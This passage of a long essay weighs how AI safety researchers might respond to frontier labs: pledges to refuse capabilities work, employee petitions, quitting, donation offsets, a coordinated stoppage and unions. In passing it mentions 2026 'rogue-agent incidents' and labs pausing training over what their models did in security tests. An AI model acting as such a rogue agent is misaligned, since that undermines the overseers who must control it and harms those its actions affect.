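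According to Benton, many safety researchers feel trapped because they believe less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Setting a condition for leaving would make them decide while the event is still hypothetical and no launch or share sale depends on the answer. It wouldn't settle which outcome is worse, and they could still change their minds later.

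The two who left Anthropic did so less than three months before its shares began trading, when staying would ordinarily have brought them more stock. Their holdings aren't public, so how much they gave up is unknown, but they evidently didn't need a written pledge to leave at that point.

### What people commit to by signing a joint statement

Far more lab employees have signed joint statements than have resigned. In 2026 they made at least four substantial requests to people more powerful than themselves.

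| Statement | Signatures | What the signers asked for | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February | Hundreds, from Google and OpenAI | That both companies' leaders jointly refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing | OpenAI announced a deal within days, and Google signed in April |
| Petition to Jeff Dean, February | About 250 | That he do everything in his power to stop a deal crossing those limits | He signed the court brief; Google signed the deal |
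| Letter to Sundar Pichai, April | More than 600 | That Google reject classified military work | Google signed at about the same time |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | More than 1,100 | That the US government support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development | Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

"We Will Not Be Divided" was meant to stop the Pentagon from playing the companies off against each other. Each company had reason to fear that its rivals would accept terms it had refused, and the letter let employees at rival companies show that they wanted the same limits. OpenAI says its agreement protects those limits, which Turner and some analysts dispute. Either way, the letter didn't require signers to do anything once their employer made a deal, so a signer could go back to improving Gemini without breaking a promise.

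Such letters still have some value. Signing can be risky, particularly for junior staff, and the court brief seems to have worried the Pentagon. Turner thought refusing all classified work was the wrong limit, but he signed the letter to Pichai because he preferred it to no limit at all. But an executive who sees many signatures learns how many people are unhappy, and very little about how many will stop working.

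"Pacing the Frontier" binds its signers even less, since they address a government and don't say they would take part in a slowdown themselves. thezvi praised the statement's restraint as good drafting, because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether the time to act has come. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the same caution played down the danger. He called phrases such as "may need" weaselly, though he welcomed the admission that society might have to buy time.

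thezvi also passes on a count by Andrew Trask of how many people at each company had signed by the evening of 28 July. It came to 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind unit. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so these shares are rough. They probably reflect how acceptable it was to sign at each company as well as how worried people were.

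Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signer, said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now "kind of" wishes it were harder, but he did not promise to stop looking for them. By September more than 1,300 people had signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training to investigate what their models had done during security tests. OpenAI did not stop for long. It told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, Nolan reported. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer had both signed the statement a month earlier. The new training did not break their commitment, because the statement did not require signers to hold back any work.

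One more sentence could have turned some of these requests into commitments. The employees who wrote to Pichai could have added that they would not work on the classified version of Gemini if Google went ahead with it. Far fewer would probably have signed, but Google would have known which work it might have to do without them.

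## Rival proposals: quitting, not joining, donating, stopping together

Someone who keeps leogao's pledge still works for a frontier lab, and some of his critics object to that. The commenter who called safety staff "enablers for capabilities anyway" pointed to safety methods such as RLHF that had turned into products. Employing safety staff also makes a lab look serious about safety, which helps it recruit idealistic people for capabilities research, as *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* points out. The second item of leogao's pledge can't prevent this, because the effect comes from the researcher's presence and not from any project she could turn down.

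### The case for leaving

*So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, an essay MIRI published in June 2025, calls plans to refuse capabilities work noble but badly mistaken. Its author, Joe Rogero, works in communications at MIRI and advises everyone who asks against working at such a lab.

Rogero accepts that labs have done landmark safety research, including a large share of the world's work on interpretability. He still expects it to be insufficient and to come too late, because the same companies put far more effort into making models stronger and will use any safety research that helps them do so. A researcher who finds something important may also be under contract not to take it elsewhere.

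Some people join labs so they can raise the alarm later. Rogero expects labs to keep the most worrying information among senior staff, and a newcomer is unlikely to outrank the people who already say in private that they would blow the whistle. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, since the company will probably move her away from sensitive work afterwards. So she has a reason to wait for better evidence, perhaps until it is too late. Evidence that looks damning to her may also mean little to a politician.

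To steer a lab from inside, a newcomer would have to win a position of influence without losing her own views, push the company against its financial interests and survive the reaction. Rogero thinks people have already tried this and failed. In an older forum discussion, someone guessed that one in ten researchers who joined a lab to change it would succeed, which they called a generous estimate, and that the other nine would just be giving the lab their talent.

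These arguments are stronger for a graduate deciding whether to apply than for the people leogao had in mind. Someone with five years at OpenAI may already have the access and standing that a newcomer would struggle to get. Rogero advises existing staff to move as well, but their decision depends more on what they would do next.

One commenter under the essay complained that it assumed failure. The commenter argued that if labs have even a 20 percent chance of building a superintelligence that does what people intend, a researcher who raises it to 20.01 percent has achieved something incredible. Another commenter replied with a calculation that assumed researchers at non-profits would solve the problem with 80 percent probability, given enough time. If the lab researcher's work also speeds up AI, and the lost time lowers the non-profits' chance by at least 0.0025 percentage points, she has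 done no good overall.

That figure is right if the two efforts succeed or fail independently and one success is enough. If p is the lab's chance of success and q is the non-profits', the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). A gain of 0.01 points in p adds 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 points to the total, and a loss of 0.0025 points in q subtracts 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.002. But the figure depends heavily on the non-profits having an 80 percent chance. If they had only a 10 percent chance, the lab researcher's gain would add 0.009 points, and the non-profits' chance would have to fall by about 0.011 points to cancel it, more than four times as much as before. The two commenters mostly disagreed about how much outsiders could achieve without the labs.

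In October 2026 Bengio made a gentler appeal to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He does not condemn people who stay, and he grants that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the labs' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that America must build self-improving AI before China does, and each American company's belief that only it would use such a system morally. He concludes that anyone who truly puts safety first should leave.

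He also offered them work at LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025 that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He announced that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it, and said that it still lacked time and people. Bengio was therefore recruiting as well as advising, but his offer means that a researcher can quit without giving up technical work. The sum is small by the labs' standards. At OpenAI's 2025 average, $200 million would cover a year's equity pay for about 130 employees.

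### Who would take the job instead

The usual objection to quitting is that the lab would fill the vacancy. In the discussion of leogao's proposal, one commenter expected the average replacement to be "a tiny bit less competent and a lot less risk-aware". The lab would then build much the same models with fewer people inside to object. The commenter argued that if large numbers of worried researchers had left years ago, the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 would have happened roughly a year later, at labs that disclosed less and papered over the problem. The commenter guessed that shaming researchers out of the field would slow AI by 1 percent and cut the field's awareness of risk by 10 percent.

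The advocate of quitting called this the wrong counterfactual because it compares the researcher with her successor and leaves out what she would do after quitting, such as campaigning against the lab.

Both belong in the calculation. Suppose her work at the lab does 10 units of good a year and her successor's would do 6. If she leaves, the lab's safety effort loses 4 units a year, so she should leave for any outside job in which she would do more than 4, even though she does 10 where she is. The better her successor would be, the less is lost when she leaves, although people use the replacement argument to defend staying. The argument favours staying most when the successor would lack the concern that made her useful, which is what the commenter expects.

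The argument can even justify harmful work. If she does 2 units of harm and her successor would do 5, her leaving adds 3 units of harm. Whether leogao's second item allows her to stay for that reason depends on which baseline she uses. The full effect of leaving also depends on where the successor comes from. If the lab hires from METR, METR loses a researcher and has to hire someone in turn. The figures here are invented, and real estimates would be guesses because nobody seems to have traced such a chain of hires.

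Safety staff may also do good outside their projects. In a forum argument about whether a careers site should list lab jobs, one participant thought that capabilities researchers would take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who worried about it. Even staff with no power could leave a written record of internal warnings. The opponent would count this as a benefit if some staff blew the whistle, and asked when they would resist, if not now.

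### What a leaver can do outside

The advocate of quitting cited Daniel Kokotajlo as someone who did more good by leaving than he could have by staying. Kokotajlo worked in OpenAI's governance division from 2022 and resigned in April 2024. His refusal to sign the exit agreement helped end terms that had threatened other former employees. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit in Berkeley, which in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might arrive and what could follow. He probably could not have done either while working for OpenAI.

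Kokotajlo's case makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Forecasting and governance work don't require access to unreleased models, but a researcher who tests monitors on a lab's newest agents would lose access to them if she quit. People also remember Kokotajlo because his departure had results, while others have left unnoticed. He was worth listening to partly because he had worked inside a lab and had put most of his family's wealth at risk, and he could have done neither if he had promised in 2021 never to work at a frontier lab.

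Researchers who quit may also need the support of colleagues who stay. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and that the heads of frontier labs added to it by calling for a slowdown. Other researchers had left labs with similar warnings, but this time, Nolan reported, key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. If they had all taken the advice to quit, nobody inside could have backed him up. Each further resignation probably also has less effect, so the twentieth researcher to leave is unlikely to get as much attention as Coxon did.

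### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is the most detailed defence of taking a lab job. Carlsmith had spent about seven years studying AI risk for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and was leaving to help design the specification for how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. leogao's pledge would rule out that work, so the two men disagree about the job and perhaps also about the employer.

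Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or more. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and he would prefer that none of them could try yet. He also concedes that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their specification, in which case a better specification won't help much. But he thinks an obedient model with bad enough instructions could also cause a catastrophe, and that he is unusually well suited to this work.

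He bases his judgement of Anthropic on things that a frontier lab is well placed to do, such as testing the strongest models for danger, sharing alarming results and supporting regulation. He expects Anthropic to do more of these than its rivals would, and thinks this outweighs its contribution to the race. He feels worse about the present situation when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this comparison might mislead, because one also has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. The replacement argument has the same problem, because it omits what the individual employee would otherwise be doing.

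Carlsmith doesn't think the decision to work at Anthropic depends on whether the company does more good than harm. He says a new employee by default strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, but particular people can push the other way strongly enough to justify being there. leogao presumably agrees, since he stays at OpenAI despite his low opinion of lab safety work. To guard against error, leogao would rule out a whole class of work in advance, while Carlsmith would judge each case and leave if he turned out to be wrong.

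One reader found it incredible that Carlsmith could write what amounted to a full justification for not working at Anthropic and then go to work there. The same reader thought he had ignored the option of working against the company, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith did consider the view that restraining AI development is the only thing worth working on. He replied that people also need to learn how to make powerful systems safe, and that labs can help bring restraint about. He declined to explain how he had compared the job with his other options, which makes this part of his decision hard to check.

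A year later a former colleague took a much less favourable view of the company. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes joining Anthropic in October 2024, leading a research infrastructure team and leaving in the late summer of 2026. The job was not in safety, but the criticism applies to the central part of Carlsmith's case. Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier by saying that it can't trust others to lead. Thinking better of OpenAI would make it harder for Anthropic's staff to defend their own acceleration, so they have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Zarkesh thinks this distrust has hampered cooperation between labs and between countries.

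Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with making real sacrifices by letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next frontier training run, and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Carlsmith had been wary of counting on such sacrifices, so Anthropic did better here than he had assumed. But it has also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Zarkesh did not fully see their own motivated reasoning until after leaving. Someone who has left a lucrative job also has a reason to believe that leaving was right, but the letter still supports leogao's view that staff need to hear from outsiders while they are employed.

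Carlsmith took some precautions of this kind. Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He planned to manage his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or the shares fell, and to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of views. He said he would consider losing the ability to write publicly a strong reason to leave. These plans cover much of leogao's third and fourth items, but not the first.

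The general advice in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* falls between Rogero's and Carlsmith's positions, calling such a job an important option whose impact is hard to assess. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a lab's safety team says being "close to the action" helps a person understand how labs really develop their models and predict what they will do. That knowledge keeps some of its value after the person leaves, which is a reason to join for two or three years with a date for reconsidering, rather than refuse or join indefinitely.

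### Promising never to apply

Another commenter on leogao's proposal wanted people who worry about AI to pledge not to seek jobs at companies developing frontier models. The commenter argued that safety researchers face especially bad incentives at a company that puts capability first and makes safety statements few people believe. People who never join avoid those incentives. The commenter saw this pledge as an addition to leogao's, and thought either would be most useful if many people signed, because each signer would then know that others were worried enough to change what they do.

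A pledge not to join a lab would be far easier to check than leogao's pledge, because outsiders can usually find out where a researcher works and nobody would need to decide what counts as capabilities work. Signers would also decide before they owned any of a lab's shares, much like the students in the bargaining experiment who read the evidence before learning which side they were on.

The replacement argument applies fully here, though. If only the most worried graduates sign, labs will recruit from the others, and future safety teams will have fewer people willing to object. Signing will also show less commitment from someone no lab would hire, who gives up nothing, than from a researcher with a job offer, who might give up millions of dollars. Because the pledge says "seek", a signer could still join a lab that recruits them or buys their start-up. A lifelong promise would also keep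 signers from joining a lab that had stopped racing. A five-year term, with wording that covers accepting a job as well as applying for one, would fix most of these problems.

### Paying for the harm

Lab employees could try to make up for capabilities work instead of refusing it. One commenter suggested that they promise to offset some or all of their capability externalities with donations to safety causes, much as members of Giving What We Can promise a share of their income. The commenter didn't know how much would be enough, and asked whether it was 1, 10, 100 or even 200 percent of salary.

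One person guessed that employees would have to donate about 100 percent of their pay, on average, to offset the harm from their work, with wide variation. The same person had proposed the 20-to-1 exchange rate between safety and capabilities. At that rate, employees would have to give only 5 percent if money bought safety as readily as capabilities. The guess of 100 percent implies that a dollar buys a twentieth as much safety as capabilities. On those terms, an employee who gave away a year's pay would leave the world about where it would have been if they had taken the year off.

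The commenter who had proposed the idea liked the idea of everyone giving 10 percent of their pay. They roughly estimated that capabilities spending is 1,000 times safety spending, and that a universal 10 percent pledge would bring the ratio down to 10 to 1. This would be right only if the labs spent all their money on pay. If pay were half of capabilities spending, the pledge would move $50 of every $1,000 to safety, raising safety spending from $1 to $51 and bringing the ratio to about 20 to 1.

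| Share of capabilities spending that goes on pay | Donations for every $1,000 spent | New ratio of capabilities to safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $100 | 10 to 1 |
| 50% | $50 | 20 to 1 |
| 20% | $20 | 48 to 1 |
| 10% | $10 | 91 to 1 |

Chips, electricity and data centres take much of the rest. OpenAI's equity pay was nearly half its revenue in 2025 but a smaller share of its spending, because the company spent more than it earned. A ratio between 20 and 50 to 1 seems a fair guess. Much of the money would arrive only as shares vested.

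Even at 48 to 1, safety work would have 21 times its present budget. The money probably wouldn't do 21 times as much good, since safety groups would compete for the same few experienced researchers, many of whom already work at the labs. The ratio also includes every gift to a safety cause as safety spending, but another commenter pointed out that a promise to fund "safety causes" hardly constrains how the money is used, and that some of it might speed up capabilities.

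leogao himself saw no clean way to offset. Some harms are very hard to express in dollars, he wrote, and some ways of helping the world don't substitute for some ways of hurting it. Others put it more strongly. One said that nothing could offset building something that ends the world, and another asked what would happen if the law let people offset murder. The proposer answered that few people regard capabilities work as anything like murder, and that offsets for carbon emissions seem ethically fine.

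The carbon comparison makes offsetting look easier than it is. Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air cancels a tonne put into it, whoever emitted it. A new interpretability paper doesn't cancel a month of faster AI in this way, and it may turn out to be useless or arrive too late. The murder comparison is too harsh, because most lab employees add a small amount to a risk that many people share, and societies often charge for harms of that kind.

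The best objection to donating is that the gift can repeat the bet the donor has already made with her career. If a lab researcher believes that technical safety work will save the situation and gives her salary to more of it, a mistake in that belief would undermine both her work and her gift. The commenter who raised this thought an offset could work if the donor chose a cause that hedges against her own mistakes. For a safety researcher at Anthropic, that might be a group campaigning for a treaty that would restrain Anthropic.

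Donations of this sort would suit a capabilities researcher who doesn't intend to stop and so can't take leogao's pledge. They do little to help a signer judge well or resist a pay rise, whereas burning the money would help her resist one. Someone who has kept the pledge could still reasonably give to a hedging cause, in case she is wrong about her projects.

### Stopping together

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a stoppage of at least K months, to begin once at least N employees of each frontier lab had signed. The inspiration was a moratorium on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Biologists who had pioneered that research agreed to halt it because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. They had far less to give up than AI researchers do, because they had no product on sale and no shares that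 would lose value.

The threshold is for people who would stop if others did but see no point in stopping alone. Suppose there are three labs, N is 100, and 140 people have signed at the first, 120 at the second and 99 at the third. Nobody has to stop until one more person signs at the third lab, and then all 360 stop at once. Before that, signers give up very little, and no lab falls behind because its staff were more conscientious than a rival's.

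For the same reason, the outcome depends on the least willing lab. The proposed list has seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A thousand signatures at each of the first six would have no effect if DeepSeek stayed at 99. Leaving out the Chinese labs would make the threshold easier to reach, but Western researchers might then refuse to sign. Carlsmith raises a similar difficulty with treating the race as a dilemma that everyone could escape together, because some developers seem determined to keep going whatever others do.

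Early signatures are also easier to get than late ones. The first person to sign at a lab risks little because the trigger is far off, while the hundredth may have to walk out the next day. The count could stall just below N. It could also fall as it gets close, because the proposal suggests letting people withdraw if their circumstances change. The organisers could reduce this risk by barring withdrawals for the month before the trigger takes effect, except for people who leave their lab.

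The choice of N is also awkward because a hundred people is about 2 percent of the staff at Anthropic or OpenAI. An effective stoppage would probably need many more, or a few whom the labs can't do without. Perhaps 150 of OpenAI's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, but they weren't promising to stop work. Signers of leogao's pledge have no capabilities work to stop, so N should count only people who do.

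### Checking names and keeping jobs

Under the proposal, people would sign with their real names and prove where they work. A website would publish a running count for each lab, under a label such as "Org. A", and release the names only if the condition was met. Even if it was never met, the count might have some value as evidence of how many researchers would make a personal sacrifice to slow the race.

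Nobody has worked out how to check that signers work at a lab without alerting their employers. The obvious method is to send a code to a work email address, but the company can monitor that address, and according to the proposal there is probably no zero-risk way to do it. A lawyer could inspect payslips in person and report only the totals, which would be slow but would keep the list off a server that someone could hack. Even the survey that is supposed to come first would probably need approval from a research ethics board, since it would ask identifiable people about plans that could get them fired.

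It would be even harder to check whether people keep the promise. Colleagues can see when somebody has gone on leave, but they can't easily tell whether a researcher who comes to work and does "only safety" has stopped advancing models, for the same reasons that leogao's first item is hard to apply.

If US labour law covers the dispute at all, walking out is safer than staying and refusing part of the job. But employers can generally hire permanent replacements for strikers, and federal labour law doesn't protect supervisors, who probably include many of the senior researchers whose absence would slow a lab most. Benton warns that companies would risk antitrust liability if they agreed among themselves to hold back, which is one reason to look to employees instead.

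Foreign staff would take the greatest risk. According to a tracker the proposal cites, about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the US studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents. A researcher on an H-1B visa who lost her job on the first day of a three-month stoppage might have to leave the country before it ended. Researchers in China could face consequences beyond losing their jobs, including closer government attention.

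A commenter on the proposal doubted that a stoppage would achieve much if progress depends more on computing power than on people. The proposer replied that labs still need their researchers, but agreed that this may not last. The commenter also estimated that the developers they trusted least, such as xAI, were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's pause would fail unless those developers joined. A three-month stoppage might still get a government's attention, but it would be a poor way to buy time for research.

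### A union for lab employees

The commenter who proposed donations also mentioned a union for lab employees, to give them more bargaining power over safety and how society shares the wealth from AI. OpenAI, with about 4,500 employees, has no recognised union, while Google DeepMind's staff in Britain have voted to unionise.

A union would remove some practical obstacles to a joint stoppage. It knows where its members work, it can build a fund for people who lose pay, and it can get legal advice before anyone walks out. It could also negotiate a clause in employees' contracts that lets safety staff decline capabilities work without punishment, which no private pledge can provide.

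But a union also has to represent its other members, and many employees with valuable shares may care more about the next launch than about slowing it down. They would more readily support a right to refuse than a vote to stop the race, because an engineer who is happy to build stronger models loses little when a colleague is allowed to say no.
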